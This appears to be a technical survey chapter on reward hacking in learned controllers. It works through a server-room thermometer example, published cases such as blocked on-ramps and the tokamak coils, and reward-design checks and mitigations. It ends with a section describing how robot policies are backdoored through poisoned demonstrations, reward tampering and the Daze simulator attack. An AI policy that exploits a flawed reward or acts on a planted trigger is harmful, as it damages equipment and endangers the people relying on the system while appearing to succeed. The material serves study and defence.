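Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the separation of proxy and true reward into a definition. Write *J*₁(*P*) for the total that a policy *P* can expect to collect under one reward, and *J*₂(*P*) for its total under another. The two rewards are hackable if the available policies include some *P* and *P*′ for which

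*J*₁(*P*) < *J*₁(*P*′) and *J*₂(*P*) > *J*₂(*P*′).

Switching from *P* to *P*′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In the server room, *P* removes 10 kW without using the vent, while *P*′ uses the vent and removes 3 kW. The proxy reward rises from −10 to −3, and the true reward falls from −10 to −38.

Whether the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair depends on which policies are available. If the engineers fasten the vent in place, the two rewards are equal for every remaining policy, so the pair is no longer hackable.

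Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values all three equally. A proxy reward that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is not hackable, because the robot can never score more points by cleaning fewer rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

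Such safe simplifications disappear once a controller may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are then always hackable, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The simplest version of the argument takes two rewards that agree on the best policy and on the worst. A controller could toss a weighted coin once at the start, then follow the best policy on heads and the worst on tails. Under each reward, any other policy has the same value as a coin with some chance of heads. If that chance is 60% under one reward and 70% under the other, a coin with a 65% chance beats the policy under the first reward and loses to it under the second. The pair is therefore hackable unless every policy matches the same coin under both rewards.

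This is a very strict standard. Suppose the vent is fixed, and the designers think each degree above 24 °C should carry a penalty of 7 points instead of 5. Training on the 5-point proxy would still end at the right policy, since both rewards are highest at 10 kW. But removing 9 kW scores higher than removing 15 kW under the proxy (−14 against −15) and lower under the true reward (−16 against −15), so the pair of rewards is hackable. The definition covers any change of policy that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, including changes that training would never make. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative, and suggest future work on proxies that are approximately safe, or safe under limited optimisation.

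In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the standard too restrictive and start from how people choose a reward. Designers picture ordinary behaviour, such as normal driving, and pick a measure that follows their goal under those conditions. Laidlaw and colleagues represent this behaviour by a base policy and call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy.

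In the server room, the base policy might be a conventional controller that leaves the vent alone and keeps the room between 24 °C and 26 °C. Under this controller, the proxy and the true reward are perfectly correlated, and the true reward never falls below −18. The policy that uses the vent earns a true reward of −38, so it counts as reward hacking. The conventional controller's records contain no moment when cold air blew at the thermometer, so studying them would not reveal that the correlation breaks when this happens.

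This definition is more practical, but its result depends on which base policy is chosen. If the old controller removed only 1 kW, it earned a true reward of −46, and the policy that chills the thermometer would count as an improvement even though it still damages the equipment.

A policy can also depart from ordinary behaviour through a series of actions that each look normal. In a simulation of insulin dosing, Laidlaw and colleagues used a reward that penalised the cost of insulin. They describe a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. The doses were similar, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. In a control loop, small differences add up because each command changes the conditions for the next.

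### What earlier policies exploited

The best-known cases of reward hacking in machines are old, and most come from simulators. They are still useful because they show where a policy can gain an advantage and what engineers would have to fix.

In the block-stacking case, the weakness was in the reward formula. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes a simulation in which a robot arm had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. According to the usual account, one version of the formula rewarded the height of the first brick's underside, so the policy flipped the brick over. In an older case, from 1994, a computer evolved simulated creatures to walk. As *AI Finds A Way* retells it, the score was the horizontal speed of a creature's centre of mass, and evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over.

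The 2026 catalogue adds details of a subtler case from simulated robotics. Researchers trained a program to disturb a robot policy by changing the resistance in the robot's joints, so that the policy would learn to cope. They rewarded the program for the gap between that policy's score and a rival policy's score. The program appeared to distinguish the two, disturbing the first heavily and making the task easy for the rival. This widened the gap but did not give the first policy useful practice. The researchers never fully worked out how the program recognised which policy it was facing.

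The robot hand from 2017 exploited the limited view of the people judging it. They watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which the hand came closer to grasping an object. The clips showed the scene from only one side, so the policy learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A learned verifier, a model that judges whether a robot completed its task, can replace these human judges. *No Free Checker* (2026) surveys such verifiers and their vulnerability to reward hacking.

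A controller can exploit sensor faults in much the same way. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* includes a simulation based on real faults in the motion sensors of legged robots. When the simulated robot moved fast enough and hit the ground hard enough, the fault added ten times the contact force to its reward. A policy trained with the fault did worse at the intended task than one trained without it.

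In other cases the weakness was in the simulator. In a 2020 hide-and-seek game, the simulator let players apply a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground, so the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the other team's shelter. The hiders learned to remove ramps from the game by pushing them through a wall at just the right angle.

A missing rule can have a similar effect even when the physics is sound. In a 2024 experiment described in *AI Finds A Way*, researchers searched for different ways a simulated humanoid robot could walk, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed zero contact was impossible. When they removed the rule that ended a trial if the robot's torso dropped too low, the robot fell over and slid on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground.

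A simulator learned from data is even easier to exploit, because it may be badly wrong about situations its data did not cover. In 2018, researchers trained a policy inside a neural network that imitated the video game *Doom*. The policy learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting. The researchers warned that such policies usually fail in the real game. A policy trained on a plant's past records may also choose actions absent from those records because the training program wrongly predicts a high reward for them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this as an example of reward hacking, which it calls a "practical daily issue".

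The weakness can also lie in the physical equipment. Amodei and colleagues cited a circuit that picked up a nearby computer's emissions. It came from a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, who let an evolutionary search connect electronic parts on a real board to produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They removed the capacitors, which such a circuit normally needs to keep time. Their score rewarded any output, even noise, and measured stability over only two thousandths of a second. The winning circuit used the tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified the radio signals it received. Its output was stable just long enough to earn a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that the frequency fluctuated rapidly.

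The most relevant newer case in *AI Finds A Way* involves a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. In work published in 2022, a learned controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible for such a controller. It partly used coils that the engineers had installed for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists feared that the controller would eventually break the reactor, so they asked the team not to use it again. The team then successfully retrained it without access to those coils. This account comes from an interview with one of the lead researchers and includes no measurements of the strain, but it describes a real machine and a controller that met its stated objective.

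### What happens as policies become more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied when reward hacking sets in, which single cases cannot show. They trained policies on nine deliberately flawed rewards across four simulations, then scored each policy on the true reward. The simulations covered road traffic, a pandemic, the Atari game *Riverraid* and insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. As a rough measure of capability, they mainly used the size of the neural network, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

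| Simulation | Flaw in the stated reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
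| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In the test that rewarded average speed, cars from an on-ramp had to join a highway full of simulated human drivers. The policy controlled the acceleration of some of the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the highway traffic no longer had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the people in the stopped cars remained on the ramp. Suppose ten cars are all travelling at 25 metres per second. If one stops and the other nine speed up to 30, the average rises from 25 to 27.

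In three other cases, the true reward also dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. A small policy's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how a larger one trained on the same reward will behave. In the server room example, a policy gains nothing from the vent at 10 kW until it also cuts the cooling, which may be one reason for a sudden change. Pan and colleagues do not test that explanation.

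The insulin-dosing policy came to exploit its reward without a sudden shift. Every five minutes it read the patient's recent glucose levels and doses and decided how much insulin to give. The stated reward measured health risk, while the true reward was the total cost of insulin and hospital visits, for a patient who wanted the cheapest plan. Larger networks further reduced the risk of dangerously low glucose, but they used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall at the prices Pan and colleagues assumed. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so about 4,200 extra units would cancel the saving from one avoided visit.

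Whether this is a failure is debatable, because the patient was healthier. The pandemic result is also debatable, because larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but lost points for political cost. The clearest failures therefore come from a single traffic simulator, as do three of the four sudden shifts.

Network size is also an imperfect measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues tried others. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the stated reward about the same and lowered the true one. In the pandemic simulation, more infection testing had a similar but smaller effect. In *Riverraid*, longer training on a reward that under-penalised jerky movement raised the true reward at first and then lowered it, as in the server room. Skalse and colleagues note that earlier work on Atari games also found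 a sudden collapse during training.

Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the flawed rewards and the true rewards over 30 runs of each policy. In most cases it was strongly positive, and it was still high after training, though lower than near the start. A high correlation therefore gives engineers little assurance that a controller is not exploiting its reward, even when they measure it on the trained policy.

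They also tested whether a program could spot the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They measured how often each detector gave a bad policy a higher suspicion score than a good one, which would happen half the time by chance. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic task but only 45.2% on the pandemic task. All three detectors with reported results scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks. The percentages are imprecise because each task had only 10 to 23 policies, but none of the detectors was reliable.

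Laidlaw and colleagues later returned to three of the simulations. They again found that a reward for average speed led the policy to block the on-ramp. For insulin, they swapped the two rewards, so that the stated reward favoured saving money and the true reward measured health. The table gives the true reward for the base policy and the median true reward across five training runs for the other policies. Higher is better.

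| Simulation | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |

In all three simulations, training on the proxy reward led to worse performance than keeping the base policy. These results strengthen the evidence that plausible rewards can fail badly. They do not test the sudden shifts, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared ways of restraining the training and did not vary network size.

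### How much of this happened on real machines

Very little of the evidence comes from real machines. The traffic and insulin studies were done entirely in simulation. Of the 26 cases in *AI Finds A Way*, only the radio circuit and the tokamak clearly ran on physical equipment, and both were research experiments. The catalogue combines surprising stories requested from the compilers' colleagues with others from published accounts, so it can show how varied reward hacking is but not how common it is.

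Few cases of reward hacking are known in deployed machines, but that does not mean the machines are safe. As the review by Ullah and colleagues showed, few studies of learned control get beyond simulation, so there have been few opportunities to observe a failure. Companies also have little reason to publish failures, and engineers may catch many hacks before a machine goes into service. Nobody can give a reliable rate for reward hacking in deployed machines without knowing how much each of these factors contributes to the shortage of cases.

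Tricks learned in a simulator fail on real hardware if they depend on impossible physics. For example, no real robot can surf on a box by pushing on itself in mid-air. But a policy that has stopped learning will go on issuing the same commands, and the machine's response to them may be untested. The policy may also never have learned to do the job properly, because the trick earned more reward.

Tricks that use real physics can work as well outside the simulator. As in simulation, a car that stops on a real on-ramp lets highway traffic move faster, and cold air cools a real thermometer. If the simulated vent behaves like the real one, the server-room policy will overheat the real equipment.

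*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) shows that harmful behaviour deliberately planted in a policy during training in simulation can survive the move to hardware. The researchers trained policies in simulators that closely matched two real test areas, then ran them on a wheeled robot and a robot with an arm, both guided by depth cameras. The harmful behaviour appeared on the robots when the researchers presented its trigger. Because they had planted the behaviour, the experiment does not show how often reward hacks that a policy learns on its own would carry over.

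Real hardware also offers ways to exploit a reward that a simulator may leave out. The radio circuit depended on signals from computers in the same laboratory, which a simulation of the board alone would not have included. The tokamak's controller passed its test on the real machine and kept the plasma stable, but the physicists objected because they knew what the coils were for and what the strain could do to the reactor.

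## Designing and checking a reward before deployment

Because some hacks carry over from the simulator to the real machine, it is best to find them before deployment. The work goes in this order:

1. Write down the outcome the machine should achieve.
2. Choose a way to measure that outcome that plays no part in the reward.
3. Look for cheap ways to raise the score without achieving the outcome.
4. Train the policy, if necessary with a method that limits reward hacking.
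5. Compare the score with the separate measurement throughout training.
6. Inspect the runs with the highest scores.

If one of these steps turns up a problem, the designers change the reward or the equipment and go back to step 3.

### The outcome and its separate measurement

In the server room, the desired outcome is to keep the equipment below 30 °C at a reasonable electricity cost. A temperature sensor that the reward program does not read, placed inside one of the servers and out of the vent's reach, could provide a separate measurement.

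Designers often reward behaviour that usually leads to the outcome they want, instead of the outcome itself. This practice, called reward shaping, can speed up learning. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found it in at least 13 of 19 published papers on learned driving. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely had this guarantee.

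Frequent rewards seem to reduce reward hacking. In 600 simulated training runs, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, 2025) saw less hacking when rewards were frequent than when they were rare, but how closely the reward matched the true objective mattered more.

The separate measurement is necessary to detect hacking. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for language models that learn from a pass-or-fail checker. If the checker passes some wrong answers, the training record would look the same as if those answers were right. The record holds only the answers, the verdicts and anything computed from them, so a program that reads nothing else cannot tell whether hacking has occurred.

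The same reasoning applies to the room with the vent, where the thermometer reads 24 °C whether or not the room is that cool. An engineer might notice that the unit removes 3 kW while the equipment gives off 10 kW. But the engineer would have to know the equipment's heat output, which the reward does not include.

### Checks a designer can run by hand

From their review, Knox and colleagues derived eight checks that need little more than a calculator. Failing any of the first four means the reward is flawed, while failing any of the others is a warning.

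| Question | Example from driving |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for methods instead of outcomes? | A penalty for changing lanes |
| Does it rank two runs differently from how people would? | A crash scores higher than staying parked |
| Does it allow more risk than people would accept? | Driving pays even with frequent collisions |
| Does a trained policy use a loophole? | A car circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly |
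| Does the reward leave out an outcome? | Passenger comfort |
| Does it count one outcome twice? | A collision penalty and a repair bill both cover damage to the car |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All eight teams that described their process had done so |
| Is the written specification incomplete? | Nine of ten papers left something out |

Knox and colleagues applied the ranking check to a car that stays parked and one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine papers gave enough detail to work out both scores, and in seven of them the car that crashed scored higher. The reward for the server room with the vent fails the same check, because the run that damages the equipment scores −3 and the best honest run scores −10.

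The risk check asks how often a car could crash before the reward made it better to stay parked. Suppose a car earns 0 points for staying parked, 10 for completing a 10 km trip and −90 for a trip that ends in a crash halfway. If nine trips in ten succeed, the average is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0,

the same as staying parked. Nine full trips and one half trip cover 95 km, so driving pays for any car that averages more than 95 km between collisions. To raise that distance to a million kilometres, the designers would have to score the crash at about −1 million points.

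None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest still made driving worthwhile at about 2,000 times that driver's collision rate. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety is the wrong standard.)

Such low penalties have a practical use early in training, when the policy crashes constantly and may learn never to move if the penalty is realistic. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves, so that the final policy is trained on the right reward.

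These checks take little effort, but they find only the problems that someone thinks to check for. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it impractical to search by hand for every unintended behaviour a driving reward might encourage. It suggests programs that generate critical traffic scenarios as a possible first step towards automatic checks.

### Repairing the server room

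The ranking check has shown that the reward for the server room is wrong. The fault is in the temperature measurement. The thermometer in the hacked run reads 24 °C, so the run incurs no temperature penalty, and raising the penalty, say from 5 points per degree to 50, would not change the run's score.

Suppose the engineers install three thermometers and compute the reward from the median, the middle one of the three readings. If the policy repeats its old trick, with 3 kW of cooling and the vent aimed at one thermometer, the other two still read 31 °C. So does the median, and the score is

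−3 − 5 × 7 = −38.

The old trick is now far worse than real cooling. Averaging the three thermometers would have been a weaker fix, because one that reads 7 degrees low still lowers the average by 2.3 degrees.

But the vent may also have an angle that sends air over two thermometers. Suppose the air is more spread out at that angle and each of the two reads only 4 degrees low. The median is then also 4 degrees low. If the policy removes 6 kW, the room settles at 28 °C, the median reads 24 °C, and the score is −6, which is still better than −10.

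| What the reward uses | What the vent chills | Heat removed | True temperature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thermometer | That one, by 7 degrees | 3 kW | 31 °C | −3 |
| Average of three | One, by 7 degrees | 7.7 kW | 26.3 °C | −7.7 |
| Median of three | One, by 7 degrees | 3 kW | 31 °C | −38 |
| Median of three | Two, by 4 degrees | 6 kW | 28 °C | −6 |
| Any of these | None | 10 kW | 24 °C | −10 |

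At 28 °C the equipment survives, but the policy is still hacking its reward, and the safety margin has shrunk from six degrees to two. In general, a policy that can lower the median by *d* degrees gains *d* points and leaves the room *d* degrees warmer. It would score higher without the trick only if carrying it out lost more than *d* points. For example, if the policy had to run a 5 kW fan to reach the second thermometer, it would score −11 and would do better by cooling the room.

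Redundancy helps only where the policy cannot easily influence most of the sensors. Three thermometers on one shelf are little better than one, because a single stream of air can chill them all. The engineers should spread them out, for example on the far wall, in the return duct and inside a rack. They could also fix the vent in place, but they would lose the ability to adjust it. A minimum cooling level would protect the equipment too, though the policy would still gain reward by chilling the thermometers.

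### Keeping the policy close to a trusted one

Some loopholes will get past these checks. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed keeping a policy trained on a flawed reward close to one that people already trust, such as a building's old controller. They subtract a penalty from the new policy's score, and the penalty grows as the policy's behaviour departs from the trusted one's.

The penalty depends on how much time each policy spends in each combination of situation and action. Write *q* for the trusted policy's share of time in one combination and *p* for the new policy's share. Adding up *p*²/*q* over all combinations and subtracting 1 gives the chi-squared divergence. It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and very large when the new policy spends much of its time on something the trusted one hardly ever does. Training then maximises

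stated reward − λ × √divergence, with λ = σ × √(1 − *r*²).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the stated reward under the trusted policy, and *r* is the correlation between the stated and true rewards under that policy. A weak correlation gives a large λ, which encourages the policy to stay close to the trusted one (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, 2026).

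Suppose the server room has one thermometer again, and its old controller uses only three settings.

| Setting | Old controller's share of time | Stated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kW, vent into the room | 49% | −10 | −10 |
| 8 kW, vent into the room | 50% | −18 | −18 |
| 3 kW, vent at the thermometer | 1% | −3 | −38 |

These figures give a correlation of 0.69 and a λ of about 3. The old controller averages −13.9 and incurs no penalty. With the penalty, a policy that always removes 10 kW of heat again scores highest, at −13.0, while one that always chills the thermometer scores −32.7.

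The penalty does not remove the hack entirely. The policy with the highest penalised score, about −12.8, removes 10 kW for 96% of the time and chills the thermometer for the other 4%. Its true reward is about −11.2, better than the old controller's −14.3, but it chills the thermometer four times as often as the old controller did.

The designers also need their separate measurement to calculate the correlation, because the calculation uses the last column of the table. This fits with Moya and colleagues' proof that, without outside information about correctness, a penalty of this kind cannot guarantee fewer wrong answers while preserving the right ones.

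Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on the simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing. They compared it with a penalty on differences in actions alone, the usual practice for language models. For each method, the table shows how much of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward it closed, calculated from the median of five runs.

| Simulation | Penalty on actions alone | Penalty on situations and actions |
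|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 73% | 84% |
| Pandemic | None (slightly worse than the base policy) | 11% |
| Insulin | None (worse than the base policy) | 86% |

All the penalised policies avoided the disasters that came from training on the flawed reward alone. The action penalty did poorly on insulin because the slightly low doses described earlier barely increase it.

The results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they use the best of several penalty strengths, and designers who cannot measure the true reward would not know which one to choose. The method also requires a second neural network to estimate the divergence. A policy that must stay near the old one may miss large improvements, which could be why the pandemic policy gained so little.

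*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* supports that last objection. For four small grid puzzles, the researchers looked for any penalty strength that would rank the ideal policy above both the cautious starting policy and the hacking one. They found none in any of ten runs for one puzzle, and for another they found one in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on how they set up the policies. They were arguing for a rival method and compared finished policies instead of training new ones with the penalty, so the result is more a warning about the approach than a measurement of how often it fails.

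### Screening experience before learning from it

Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) needs no trusted policy. It examines each new experience (a situation, an action, the reward that followed and the next situation) before the policy learns from it.

1. The designers collect some experience that contains no hacking. A program learns from it to predict the reward for each action and the total reward to expect later.
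2. During training, if a reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the program makes two copies of the learner.
3. It trains both copies for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
4. It runs the two resulting policies from the same starting points and scores them with the predictions as they stood before the new experience.
5. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience and restarts the trial. Otherwise the real policy learns from it.

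The copies need substantial training, by default 5,000 steps in the grid puzzles. The check was unreliable when the researchers compared policies before and after a single step, because one step hardly changes a policy, and by the time its behaviour shifts, the predictions already reflect the false reward. If the estimated scores are always within ε of the true scores, the true performance of a copy trained with an accepted experience is at most 2ε below that of the copy trained without it.

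The most relevant test used the simulated walking robot described earlier, whose faulty motion sensors gave it a false bonus. Random movements rarely triggered the bonus, so they could supply the hack-free experience for step 1. Over ten runs, MCVL's policies walked about as well as policies trained without the fault. Training took 206 minutes instead of 68. In two other simulated robot tests, training took 1.8 and 4.2 times as long as usual.

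A method that needs less computation did nearly as well. The researchers froze the reward predictions after step 1 and trained the policy on those alone, without screening. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including all three simulated robots. But in one of the walking runs, the policy exploited errors in the frozen predictions, and its predicted score rose far above anything achievable while its walking collapsed. The method also failed badly in a puzzle where the penalty for a shortcut depended on whether a supervisor was present, while MCVL succeeded. It seems sensible to try frozen predictions first and add screening where they fail.

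MCVL would probably not prevent the server-room hack on its own. If its reward model receives the thermometer reading and the heat removed as inputs, it will correctly predict −3 for the hacked run, so there will be no prediction error to trigger the check. The researchers ran into this problem in a puzzle where a robot waters tomatoes and can make them all look watered by stepping on a bucket. MCVL prevented the hack only when they gave it a model that tracked which tomatoes were really wet.

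It also fails if the trick already earns reward in the early experience, as when a boat-racing game gives points for collecting boosts and the boat circles to collect more. In all but one of the tests, the program ran the copies in the simulator, which nobody can do with a real plant. The program would need a learned model of the plant instead, and the researchers had tried using a learned model only in one simple puzzle.

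### Comparing the measures and inspecting the best runs

During training, the designers should plot the separate measurement beside the score. In the server room, the score would keep improving after the hack began, but the sensor inside the server would show the temperature rising.

Shihab and colleagues automated this kind of comparison. One of their six detectors raises an alarm when the correlation between the stated reward and the true objective drops well below its usual level, and others look for odd sequences of actions or impossible scores. Experts judged that 21.3% of 2,156 episodes from 15 simulated environments contained hacking. The combined detectors caught 81.7% of those, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. With a simple threshold on the ratio between the stated reward and the true objective, only 42.3% of alarms were correct.

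Hacking mostly appeared partway through training, between episodes 200 and 800. About two-thirds of cases developed gradually and a quarter began suddenly, so a single check at the start or end is not enough. By combining remedies, the researchers reduced hacking by 54.6% but also reduced performance by 9.1%, and they expect a worse trade-off in real use. Their detectors also need a well-defined true objective, so designers have to return to steps 1 and 2.

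The highest-scoring runs are worth inspecting individually because any error in the reward is most likely to show up there. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a run with suspicious behaviour, changing as little as possible to remove it, and rescoring the run. The hacked run in the server room scores −3. With the vent turned away and everything else the same, it scores −38. The vent is a loophole because the better-behaved run scores 35 points less.

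Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) turn a similar idea into an automatic test in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The test makes controlled changes to separate real improvement from gains that depend on something irrelevant, such as a bug in the simulated physics. They report the same detection figures on the same number of labelled episodes as the 2025 paper, so the results are not independent confirmation.

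Knox and colleagues warn that if designers close a loophole by adjusting the reward's weights until the policy behaves as intended, the new reward may suit only the learning algorithm and the length of training used in the trials. They suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer, which gives it more time to find another loophole. They advise changing the true reward only when designers have learned something from a run about the outcome they want or how to measure it. The vent case justifies a change because the designers learned from it that the thermometer did not represent the room.

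### When a learned model supplies the reward

Many robot tasks, such as folding a shirt neatly, have no single sensor that can measure success, so developers increasingly train robots on the judgements of a learned verifier. *No Free Checker*, which surveys roughly 150 verifiers of all kinds, describes a system called RECAP that learned to judge progress from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. Training on those judgements more than doubled the robot's throughput on the hardest household tasks and roughly halved its failure rate.

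Developers usually validate a verifier by measuring how often it agrees with people on a fixed set of recorded runs. This is reasonable evidence if the verifier will only sort recordings, because occasional mistakes average out. A verifier that supplies the reward has to meet a much stricter standard, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. If the verifier passes even one kind of failure, the policy may learn to produce it, however rare it is in the recordings. The survey cites one such mistake, from a test in which general-purpose vision models judged that a failed attempt to open a drawer had succeeded.

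Researchers have measured how far language models can exploit learned judges before real performance falls. The survey *No Free Checker* reports that nobody has yet done the same for robots, and that no shared benchmark compares how exploitable different robot verifiers are. Every accuracy figure it collected came from runs in which no policy had been optimised against the verifier, so the figures are likely to overstate how reliable a verifier is as a reward.

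Some verifiers come with an error margin calculated from earlier runs, for example one wide enough to contain the true outcome 95% of the time. The calculation assumes that later runs resemble the earlier ones. Training against the verifier changes the runs, so developers have to recalculate the margin after each round of training.

The survey proposes rescoring the robot's runs with a panel of verifiers that were not used to train the policy. The developers score an early and a late version of the policy, then divide the gain in the panel's score by the gain in the training verifier's score. If the training verifier's pass rate rises from 40% to 90% and the panel's rises from 38% to 48%, the ratio is 10/50, or 0.2, so only a fifth of the apparent gain appears in the panel's scores. A negative ratio would mean that the panel's score fell as the training reward rose. The ratio is unstable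 when the training verifier's gain is small, so the developers should report both gains alongside it. They can also calculate the panel's rejection rate among runs that passed the training verifier.

Using a panel of verifiers requires building extra verifiers and more computing, but no new robot trials if the developers have kept recordings. Its main weakness is that verifiers with the same input can all make the same mistake. The robot hand that blocked the camera's view of an object would probably have fooled every verifier that watched through that camera. At least some of the verifiers should therefore have a different view, and a person should inspect a sample of the objects directly.

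## Protecting training data, models and simulators from tampering

A well-designed reward does not protect a policy if someone has tampered with what it learns from. Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of anything that shapes training, such as recorded data, rewards or a simulator. Sometimes it just makes a model worse, as in the warfarin experiment, where false records changed the recommended doses. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as an object in front of the camera or an odd word in an instruction. The model then does what the attacker trained it to do.

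Planting a backdoor requires access to the training, but triggering it may require no more access than the visitor with the cold pack needed.

### What the attacker has to reach

Many robots learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot carrying out a task correctly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, poisoned 1% of the demonstrations used to train four vision-language-action models and tested the models in simulation. When a trigger object was in view, the robots completed the attacker's task instead of the instructed one in an average of 78.2% of trials. For example, a robot might pick up a cup when told to pick up a bowl. Success at normal tasks fell by only about 4 percentage points.

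These figures overstate what someone could do by contributing data alone, because the researchers also knew the models' inner workings, used that knowledge to design the trigger, and changed the fine-tuning (the extra training that adapts a model to a particular job). Two older attacks that mixed false demonstrations into ordinary training averaged only 13.0% and 15.5% with the same share of poisoned data. *BadVLA* (2025) reports a similar gap between its special training method, which produced attack success rates above 95%, and simple poisoning, which either ruined the model's normal performance or failed to make it respond to the trigger. A company that lets an outsider fine-tune its model therefore probably takes a bigger risk than one that accepts a few outside recordings.

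The finished model file holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An attacker with write access to this file can substitute a backdoored version trained elsewhere, without poisoning the original training data.

Attacks on reinforcement learning have usually targeted the reward. TrojDRL (2019) and Q-Incept (2025) alter both the policy's actions and its rewards during training. SleeperNets (2024) changes the recorded rewards after a training episode ends. This often requires malicious software with direct access to the training computer's memory.

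### A simulator that teaches the backdoor

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues at Northeastern University asked whether a simulator's developer could plant a backdoor without changing the reward. Common robotics simulators receive an action and return the next state, and the user's own program calculates the reward. The developer cannot see or change the reward and does not know the user's task.

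The Daze attack penalizes a policy for ignoring the trigger. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to what the policy observes. If the policy responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator does not carry it out, and training continues normally. If the policy does anything else, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones. Random actions do badly at almost any task, so the policy collects less reward, and ordinary training teaches it to choose the attacker's action when the trigger appears.

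Suppose the controller in the original server room, without the vent, also reads a humidity sensor that the reward ignores. The simulator's developer picks a humidity of 0% as the trigger and "no cooling" as the chosen action. A controller that removes 10 kW scores −10 at each decision. If it also removes 10 kW when the humidity reads 0%, the simulator sets the next three cooling levels at random between 0 and 10 kW. The score for a cooling level of *c* kW is 4*c* − 50, and the random levels average 5 kW, so the controller scores an average of −30 on each of those three decisions. In total, it loses an average of 60 points compared with removing 10 kW each time.

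The controller's score doesn't drop if it responds to 0% humidity with no cooling, because the simulated room never receives that command. The highest-scoring policy therefore removes 10 kW at every normal reading and nothing when the humidity reads 0%. In the real room the command takes effect, so anyone who can make the humidity sensor read zero can make the room heat up to 34 °C. As with the altered reward, the engineers would have to retrain the policy in a clean simulator.

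Rathbun and colleagues proved that, in tasks where random actions are never the best choice, a policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears. They also proved that this policy is optimal in the untampered simulator, so the backdoor does not reduce its performance in normal use. Real training rarely produces an optimal policy, so they also measured the effect in simulation.

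| Simulated task | Attack success rate | Normal score with the backdoor | Normal score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (two-legged runner) | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper (one-legged jumper) | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection (wheeled robot crosses a junction) | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter (robot carries a ball on a plate) | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 |

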